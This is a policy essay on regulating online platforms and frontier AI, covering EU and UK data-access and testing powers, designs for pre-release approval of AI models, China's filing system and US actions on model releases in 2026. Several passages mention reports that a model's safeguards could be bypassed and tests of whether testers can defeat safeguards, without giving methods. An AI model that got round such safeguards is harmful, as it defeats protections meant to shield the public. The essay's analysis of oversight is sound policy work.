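Researchers who want public data, such as posts and their view counts, apply directly to the platform. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) state that applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to a conference report by Bruns. Of the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, €40 million was for X's failures in providing this access, as Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) note in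 *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*.

For data that are not public, researchers need a national regulator's approval. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions:

- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of funding
- adequate security and confidentiality
- a request that is necessary and proportionate
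- a purpose connected with systemic risk in the DSA's sense, or with measures to reduce it
- free publication of the results

If the regulator approves a researcher's application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for amendments and propose mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Its preamble names data that researchers may request, including data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests. Platforms should also supply documents that explain the data. A platform's commercial objections may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

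These rules could give researchers much of what an inspector would want, but they have so far produced little. In September 2025, 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator planned to make a total of 602 requests within a year (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*). By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the route opened, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in September that regulators had approved none. She also called the platforms' catalogues of available data highly superficial, which makes it harder for applicants to know what to request.

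DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how one of the earliest applicants sought data from TikTok. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that it had failed five of the seven conditions. Among other faults, it had not given enough proof of its independence or data security. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience does not fully explain the failure. Access may become quicker as applicants and officials learn from early cases, but an investigator with a deadline cannot yet count on getting data in time.

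Article 69 gives the Commission much more direct access. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, officials may enter a platform's premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They may also require the platform to give them access to its IT systems and algorithms and explain how these work. Auditors or other experts may accompany them. A platform must submit to an inspection ordered by formal Commission decision, and national police can help if it resists. A national court asked to authorise force may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but it may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

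Inspections under Article 69 rely on the authorities of the EU country where they take place. Officials could search a company's Dublin office, but they could not use Article 69 to force entry to the California office where its ranking engineers may work.

The Commission does not appear to have announced an inspection of any platform under Article 69, though it might have carried one out confidentially. When it opened its Snapchat investigation in 2026, it named inspections as a possible next step, according to datalawgy.

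Under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them and preserve documents. The Commission can do this without visiting the platform's offices and can appoint outside experts to help, so Article 72 is more useful than an on-site inspection for examining a feed over several months.

The clearest public example of this kind of access is from January 2025, when the Commission demanded documents from X and also requested access to some of its commercial programming interfaces. According to EU Reporter, the Commission wanted to study content moderation and how accounts go viral directly. Such an interface could help officials see that an account's audience had suddenly grown, but they would still need the change log and test results to establish why.

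The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency supplies technical staff for this work. The Commission opened it in Seville in 2023 as part of its in-house research service. The Centre's specialists can analyse a platform's documents, design tests and advise investigators, but only the Commission can compel a company to cooperate. The Commission discloses little about the Centre's work on individual cases, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many feeds it has tested or how thoroughly.

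### Tests that Ofcom can require

Ofcom can require a company to create evidence as well as hand over what it already has. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* explains that section 100 of the Online Safety Act covers notices that make a company perform a test or let officials view its systems remotely. Ofcom's statement on the guidance, *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*, adds detail on demonstrations and the use of data sets in tests. According to Bristows' *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers*, Ofcom expects ordinary screen sharing on a video call to be enough for remote viewing in most cases.

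Ofcom could give the short-video company a set of invented teenage profiles and have it rank the same videos for each profile at 4 p.m. and 1 a.m. while officials watched. The test would produce the data, so the company could not object that it had never collected any. Ofcom should choose the profiles itself, keep them secret until the test begins and record which version of the system the company used, since the company could otherwise prepare a flattering demonstration.

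Ofcom could learn how the system ranks videos by testing it on invented profiles, but it would need an experiment on real users to learn how teenagers react. A company might object that altering children's feeds goes further than the Act allows, or that the order is disproportionate. Ofcom could answer the objection about proportionality more easily if it tested a safer version of the feed against the current one.

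If remote viewing is not enough, Ofcom can in some circumstances enter and inspect business premises without a warrant after giving notice, as Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* notes. It is not publicly clear how often Ofcom has required a test or watched one remotely. Its published fines for false or missing information concern written answers.

British researchers have no working equivalent of the EU's route to private platform data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows for one, but *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) says that its governance, funding and technical design are still undecided. Boutopoulou also led the writing of a taskforce report that recommends an independent body to pass platform data to researchers. While that body is being set up, the report favours clearer rules on the automated collection of public posts and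 better ways for users to donate their data.

### Using the platforms' own experimental methods

Knott and colleagues, experts working with the Global Partnership on AI, proposed in May 2024 letting vetted researchers run A/B tests inside very large platforms under the DSA. They argue that risk assessments concern a feed's effects, and that A/B testing, which the companies already have the tools to do, is the best way to measure those effects. Researchers would not need the source code, and they could report results for large groups without disclosing anyone's personal data.

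The proposal borrows its safeguards from medical trials. Researchers would first try a change in a simulation, then on the company's own evaluators, and only then on users who had agreed to take part. An ethics committee would review each proposed test, and a selection panel would limit the number of tests and favour those with the greatest public value. Researchers would have to be independent of commercial interests, and the results would be public.

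Consent is the hardest part to reconcile with the sample sizes. Explicit consent protects users, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and 112,000 teenagers would each need to agree, probably along with their parents. Twitter avoided the problem in its long-running test by relying on its terms of service, which allowed experiments to improve its product. A regulator would find it awkward to treat acceptance of such terms as consent to a public study of harm.

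Knott and colleagues also suggest reanalysing the logs of tests that a company has already run, which exposes nobody to a new version. Regulators should probably start with those logs and order a new experiment only if an important question remains open. A new experiment would be easier to justify if it compared the current feed with a gentler one, because no participant would then receive a version that officials expected to be worse.

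The 2025 rules adopted only part of this proposal. They let researchers request the results of A/B tests but set out no procedure for running new experiments. Auditors already have wider scope, because the EU rules on DSA audits define their tests to include "experiments". Knott and colleagues doubt that auditors can make good use of this until researchers have developed suitable methods. The lack of common standards in the first DSA audits supports that concern. A Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary found that the value of an audit of recommender systems depended on which firm did it.

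Articles 69 and 72 do not expressly allow the Commission to order a new A/B test. The Commission could argue that Article 72 covers such a test because the article permits "necessary actions" to monitor compliance, but a platform could reply that access to an algorithm does not include a right to change what users see. Legislators could settle the question by adding a power to order experiments, with rules on consent, maximum length and who may see the raw results.

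## Designing an approval decision before release

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to block a launch based on the results. That power gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly. The title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices and is the usual model for such proposals.

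### Which event needs approval

A law could require approval before a developer trains a model, before its staff use it, before public release or before a major update. Release is the obvious choice, because regulators can test the finished model before the public uses it. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, compare a licence for wide release with the approval of a medicine. They add that approval at release may come too late, since someone could steal the model earlier and staff often use it before launch. They suggest a development licence as a possible complement, and note that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before test flights.

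*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that an American nuclear reactor also needs two approvals, one to build it and one to operate it. Like a reactor, a large training run needs an expensive and visible site. But engineers can predict much of how a reactor will behave from its plans, while a developer knows only roughly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. A training licence can therefore check security and planning, but not whether the finished model is safe.

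Salvador (2024) proposes in *Certified Safe* that, before a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the developer predict the model's test scores at several points during training. The regulator would set security measures based on those predictions. A developer that overestimated the scores would pay for security it didn't need, while one that underestimated them would risk a pause. If the model equalled the best existing models only a third of the way through training and was still improving fast, the regulator could halt the run.

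ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from a campaign group, would require a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, another for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and a third for applications built on a licensed model. It would also ban some abilities outright, including intelligence beyond the human level and the improvement of other AI systems. The data-centre threshold looks too low. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it, and they would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. Licensing every site of that size would take up the regulator's staff, who could be examining models.

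The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of the FDA based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, proposes a main approval when a model is released and another for high-risk applications. The AI Now Institute (2024) doubts that approval at the model's release would work. It argues that FDA-style approval suits specific applications, because nobody can list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might cause.

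| Scheme | What needs approval | How it treats later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide release, and perhaps development | A short risk assessment before each large update |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Release of the model, and high-risk applications | The developer documents planned and foreseeable changes |
| Salvador | Training above 10^26 operations, then deployment | The developer gives notice and repeats some of the tests |
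| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 operations, data centres and applications | Automatic approval for applications that add no significant ability |

A country can adopt all of this in stages. Belfield describes a path in which companies first give notice of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission, as the models become more dangerous.

Internal use is the easiest event to overlook. Salvador's scheme covers it because the developer could use the model only in the ways listed on its certificate. A simpler law could require approval before a model works as an agent on the company's own systems. Without a rule of this kind, a developer could run an unapproved model in-house indefinitely.

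### What the developer has to prove

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. The drug contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The law that followed made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the company, so missing or unclear evidence keeps the product off the market.

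Placing the burden of proof on the company has little effect unless the law defines what the company must prove. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, using trials that start with few people and move on to many. Phased release of an AI model could follow the same pattern. But a drug has a dose, a group of patients and familiar dangers, such as liver damage, which specialists have studied for decades, as Carpenter and Ezell note. An AI model has no comparable list of familiar dangers, and its benefits vary with its uses.

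Aircraft regulators set specific requirements. According to Salvador, a two-engine plane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at one stage of take-off, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add special conditions for unusual designs; the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador proposes that officials write a similar list for each AI model while it is training. The developer would then run the tests, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them with white-box access, without revealing the sample in advance. This approach is weaker for AI because aviation's requirements draw on a long record of accidents, which AI lacks. A model could therefore meet every requirement and still fail in a way that none of them covers.

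Nuclear operators make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough. Belfield suggests that AI developers could do the same before a large training run. A safety case suits a new technology better than a fixed list of requirements does, because the developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient. But it also favours developers who write persuasively, so the regulator needs experts who can find the gaps in their arguments.

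A sensible law would probably combine the two, with fixed tests for known dangers and a safety case for everything else. For hacking, the fixed test might read:

> The developer must show either that the model without safeguards cannot complete the agreed network attack, or that expert testers cannot defeat the safeguards on the customer version within 200 hours.

If approval depends on showing that a model "cannot" do something, the law or its guidance should set the maximum success rate that counts as "cannot". A model that fails all 50 of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Without a set limit, the developer will stop testing when the results look good.

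The answer also need not be a plain yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues propose four levels:

- If severe risk is very unlikely, the developer may release the model freely.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer restricts who can obtain the model's parameters and watches for problems, perhaps for a year.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds safeguards such as identity checks.
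- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model.

A marginal-risk test would count only the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. That is the right comparison for a single release, but it could allow a series of models that each add a little danger, even if the total is large.

### Deadlines and what silence means

Under the 1938 US drug law, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling it. In 1960 an FDA examiner, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required companies to have the FDA's approval before selling a drug, even if the deadline had passed.

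A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The difference is reasonable because a trial involves a limited number of people under medical supervision, while a sale can expose millions. An AI law could make the same distinction. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could offer a preview to vetted customers, but it would have to wait for a decision before launching the model generally or publishing its parameters, which it could never recall.

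Legislators should also say when the review period starts and how often the regulator may pause it. Kelsey's requests saved lives, but an understaffed or hostile agency could use the same method to block a model indefinitely without giving a reason that a court could review. Allowing one pause for missing evidence, with a written explanation, would be a fair compromise. Mark and Scher warn that the usual procedures of American agencies may be too slow for AI. To shorten the review, Salvador proposes that officials agree on the tests while the model is training and check each result as it arrives, so that only the last results need checking at the end.

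### Conditions and later changes

A regulator that can only approve or reject a model will sometimes approve one it distrusts. Conditional approval gives it a third option. In Salvador's scheme, a developer whose model is approved receives a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses, and all others are illegal. A card might allow access through the developer's own interface but forbid publication of the parameters. It might also require monitoring and a tested way of shutting the model down.

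Approval conditions need automatic penalties. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that, five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to carry out further studies. A company with a product already on sale has little reason to hurry. If an approval expired when the developer missed the deadline for a promised study, the developer would have a reason to finish on time.

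Approving a model before release also cannot settle every decision about its use. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) accepts strong controls on the release of the most capable models but argues that a bank or hospital using one should have the final say over each high-impact action, because the institution knows the circumstances and bears the consequences.

Rules for changes made after approval are probably the hardest part to draft. Carpenter and Ezell point out that retraining a model, or building new software around it, can alter its risks, so it is unclear what counts as a new product. Requiring approval for every change would stop routine repairs, but requiring it only for "new" models would encourage companies to call everything an update. In aviation, for example, Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as a variation on a 1960s design, and a new flight-control function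 then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Medical software offers a better method. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the product. The plan describes each kind of change, how the maker will test it and how it could affect patients. If the maker keeps to the plan, it needs no new application. A plan for an AI model might look like this:

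| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Stricter filters or a repaired fault | Record it |
| Retraining to improve writing or coding | Repeat the agreed tests and notify the regulator |
| Test scores above an agreed limit | Stop the update and apply for approval |
| Control of bank accounts or other powerful new tools | Apply for approval |
| Publication of the model's parameters | Apply for approval |

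The method works best when the maker can predict the effects of its changes. A hospital's scan-reading software has one task, and its maker can measure whether an update improves performance on that task. Retraining a general-purpose model to write better code may also make it better at hacking, so the plan has to require the developer to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities even when it intended a harmless improvement.

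Regulators could avoid counting versions by focusing on the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should focus mainly on developers and their procedures, and apply to developers that spend more than a certain amount on research or computing. This approach would work well with frequent updates, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, so it is better used alongside approval of the riskiest releases than in place of it.

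### China's filing system

China has the largest working system of official checks on AI services, covering both recommender systems and generative AI. A generative AI service must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China and make a separate filing for the model itself (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

The two filings differ greatly in depth. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), officials handle algorithm filings through an online system and mainly check that the company has followed the procedure. For a recommendation algorithm, the company's self-assessment must explain how it reduces risks, protects users' rights, manages content and keeps recommendations varied. Because the rules let a company file up to ten working days after it starts the service, the algorithm filing is closer to registration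 than to approval.

For a large generative model, officials review the substance. They consult the company repeatedly, online and in person, and test the model. The company first assesses itself against a national standard. A guide from Tech Jacks Solutions gives the contents of a typical application:

- at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 safety risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
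- at least 500 that it should answer
- a list of blocked keywords

Including questions that a model should answer is clever, because a model could otherwise pass the test by refusing everything. Under the 2024 version of China's requirements, a model had to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The risks covered include discrimination, leaks of personal data and "violating core socialist values", as Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* reports. Most of these risks concern what a model writes, so a pass is weak evidence about whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

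The local office of the Cyberspace Administration passes the application to the national office, which makes the final decision. A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model only needs to register locally.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Recommendation, search and generative algorithms, among others | Models that a company has built or retrained | Products that use a filed model |
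| Review | Procedural check | Documents, consultations and tests | Simplified documents |
| Time, according to Tech Jacks Solutions | 2 to more than 5 months | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Number | 3,739 generative tools by April 2025 | 796 services by February 2026 | 481 products by February 2026 |

The algorithm figure comes from Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* and excludes ordinary recommender systems. The other two totals come from Digital Policy Alert. In 2025, 446 generative AI services completed the filing process, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average filing time to two months by guiding applicants individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*). Of the 201 models counted in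 the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 109 were adapted versions of models that had already passed.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers' reports that many companies now only register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators had begun to treat registration more like a licence. For large models, the repeated consultations and official tests support Sheehan's account, while the algorithm filing fits Zhang's better. The published lists contain only successful applications, so outsiders cannot tell how many services officials refused or what changes they demanded.

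China's experience shows that a state can review hundreds of models a year, at least for content. It is a weaker guide to preventing catastrophic misuse. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the generative AI rules cover services offered to the public but not internal research and use. The translators of the national standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

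### The AI Act's conformity assessment

The AI Act also requires a check before release, but for most high-risk systems the company carries out the check and decides whether the system passes, without needing an official's approval. Before selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, a firm checks the software against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, records and human oversight, signs a declaration that it complies, adds the CE mark and registers it in an EU database.

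A minority of cases involve an outside assessor, called a notified body. The maker of a system that identifies people from their faces or other physical features needs one unless it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body. The company usually chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor's incentives resemble those of auditors under the DSA.

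A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A system that keeps learning after its release does not need a new assessment for changes that the company planned and documented in the first one, as with American medical software.

Conformity assessment takes regulators little time and money, and it makes companies gather evidence that officials can later demand. But it is a weak safeguard, because a careless company can approve its own work. It also doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. If a general-purpose model has systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, the developer can release it without waiting for the AI Office to respond to the developer's report.

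### When a review is worth its cost

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has reliable estimates. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would cause $50 billion of damage, and each day of delay costs $5 million in lost profits and benefits to users. The expected damage is then $500 million, and a 30-day review costs $150 million. The review is worth its cost only if it leads the developer to fix more than 30% of such faults (150 ÷ 500).

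That calculation assumes that the regulator never refuses a safe model. To allow for such mistakes, the condition becomes:

share of faults caught × chance of a fault × damage > cost of delay + chance the model is safe × chance of wrongly refusing it × cost of refusal

If the regulator wrongly refuses 2% of safe models and each refusal costs $5 billion, these mistakes add about $99 million (0.99 × 0.02 × $5 billion) to the expected cost of each review. The review must then catch about half of the faults to break even. If the rate of wrongful refusal rises above 7%, the review loses money even if it catches every fault.

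| What changes from the first example | Share of faults the review must catch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Regulator wrongly refuses 2% of safe models | 50% |
| Review takes 90 days | 90% |
| Chance of a fault is 5% | 6% |
| Chance of a fault is 0.1% | More than 100%, so the review cannot pay |

The chance of a fault matters most and is also the least known figure. This is a reason to require approval only for the few models likely to have dangerous abilities, and to allow the release of others after a short check. The regulator should count only the faults that remain after the developer's own tests, and only the damage that the regulator could not prevent by acting after release.

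Delay is expensive enough to justify a generous budget for the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that Britain's nuclear regulator had about £90 million a year and 700 staff, while its civil aviation regulator had at least £140 million a year and more than 1,000 staff. If each day of delay costs $5 million, cutting two reviews a year from 30 days to 15 would save $150 million, more than the nuclear regulator's annual budget.

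### The case for approval and the case against

The main argument for requiring approval is that developers will otherwise tend to accept too much risk, because they profit from an early launch while most of the damage from a serious failure would fall on other people. An approval process also gives developers a reason to share promptly what they know about a model. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies behave well in their dealings with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next product. The same should hold for AI developers, which release new models often.

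Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for approval before release, and Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies have already broken some of theirs. Some industry leaders have asked for binding rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing, and Wang reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in June 2026 for a power to block or reverse unsafe releases. Their support shows that leading developers think they could accept an approval requirement, but not that the public would benefit, because a licence can also keep out rivals.

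Critics answer that nobody can say what a developer would have to prove. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this objection to the demand that a model be "proven safe", and also raises free-speech concerns. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators ran stress tests on housing finance before the 2008 crisis, but the tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An approved AI model could similarly fail in a way its testers never imagined, and the approval might have made its users less careful.

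This is the most serious objection. It defeats any scheme that promises general safety, but it is much weaker against one that tests only for specific dangers. Testers can already measure whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, and a regulator could refuse release on that ground without claiming to know about every other danger. Medicines regulation also began narrowly, with safety alone, and American law did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell themselves treat the obstacles as reasons to experiment and learn, not as proof that approval is impossible.

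Approval could also entrench the largest companies, which can afford the tests and the lawyers. A high threshold exempts most small firms for now, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for those it does cover. But more efficient training keeps making powerful models cheaper. Salvador notes that Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model of late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters. If this trend continues, a threshold low enough to catch dangerous models will cover more small developers. Charging fees in proportion to revenue and accepting test results from a public institute would reduce the burden on them without lowering the standard.

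Delaying a release can do harm beyond lost sales. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and a month's wait could leave hospitals and banks exposed to criminals who already have another tool. The regulator can reduce much of this risk by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review. It is harder to compensate patients or researchers who would have benefited from a harmless model, which is why the rate of wrongful refusals matters so much in the cost example.

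Finally, a national regulator cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's parameters. It could forbid domestic companies to host or sell the model, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed requiring cloud providers and download sites to restrict harmful models. Those measures would keep the model out of most commercial products but would not stop a determined criminal, who needs only one copy. How useful approval is therefore depends on how far the models it covers are ahead of those anyone can download. When the lead is large, holding back a dangerous model allows time to repair software and prepare defences. Once an equally capable model is freely available, refusing to approve a domestic one prevents little misuse, so the regulator should be able to lift its restrictions quickly.

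## United States control of model releases in 2026

No US law requires a developer to get federal approval before it releases an AI model. But in 2026 federal officials used voluntary testing, requests to companies and, in one case, export-control law to influence who could use three of the most capable models and when.

### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction, judging that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic let only the US government and a few dozen technology and cybersecurity companies test the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

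The administration had previously favoured fast innovation with few rules. In May the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with three more developers, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach. An executive order followed after officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and compulsory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

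President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A "covered frontier model" is one that reaches the order's classified threshold for hacking ability. Under the Federal Register text, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The 30 days come before this limited preview, so a developer that uses the full period and then runs a preview would take well over a month to reach ordinary customers.

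The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, so major developers could decline to take part, and that the order provides no new money for the work.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence or "preclearance" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but they can still use powers that Congress has granted in other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

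### The export-control letter

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

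The administration acted because Amazon researchers had reported that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

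Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It said that other public models could already do what the report described, and that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The letter to Anthropic included no details of that evaluation, so outsiders mainly have the company's side of the technical argument.

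The order took the form of an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the bureau tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had used these letters before, for example to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. Kessler said that, unlike ordinary licence applications, the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The bureau can therefore act within hours, but nobody outside it has to review its reasoning first.

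Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the requirement to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

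### Why everyone lost access

Export law can apply to a transfer that never leaves the United States. If a company in Chicago releases controlled technology to a Canadian employee on a temporary visa, the law may treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter applied this rule, so it covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American citizens and permanent residents could still use the models.

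HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship.

Even a fairly good check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If 10 million foreigners had tried to log in and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, the company would have provided unlicensed access to 10,000 people. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, presumably to prepare for another similar order.

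Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew a ban on foreigners would remove the models for everyone, and wanted that result. The earlier request to pause the whole release makes this plausible but does not prove it.

The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Fable users receive answers to their questions but never obtain the model's parameters, and the export-control bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

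The Commerce Department's best reply is that foreign companies could acquire some of Fable's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on Fable's answers, without seeing its parameters. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country already exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

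Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

### How the restrictions ended

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. According to the wording quoted by Tech Policy Press, the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline.

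The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the date. The company restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It also restored Mythos 5 to the approved US organisations and continued to discuss wider access with the government.

According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four:

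- to give designated officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models
- to tell the government quickly about serious ways around its safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic presented these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, not as conditions of a licence. Publicly, Lutnick said only that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). It is therefore unclear what the government could do, beyond sending another letter, if Anthropic broke a commitment.

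Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the flaw required a worldwide recall instead of a repair while the model stayed online.

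### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model in advance. Its source said that the model's abilities were "Mythos-like" and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

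OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and shared the participants' names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to the public two days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

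The preview lasted 13 days, almost as long as the Fable recall, but probably did far less damage. Few customers had built anything on GPT-5.6, whereas businesses using Fable lost a working tool without warning. Officials could also test the model while only vetted partners had it. If a government is going to intervene at all, this is a strong practical reason to do so before launch.

### The August framework and the September accord

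The executive order gave officials until 1 August to set out how the voluntary reviews would work. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had shown the resulting framework to a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but that the White House had no plans to publish it.

It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute because it often tests American models before their release.

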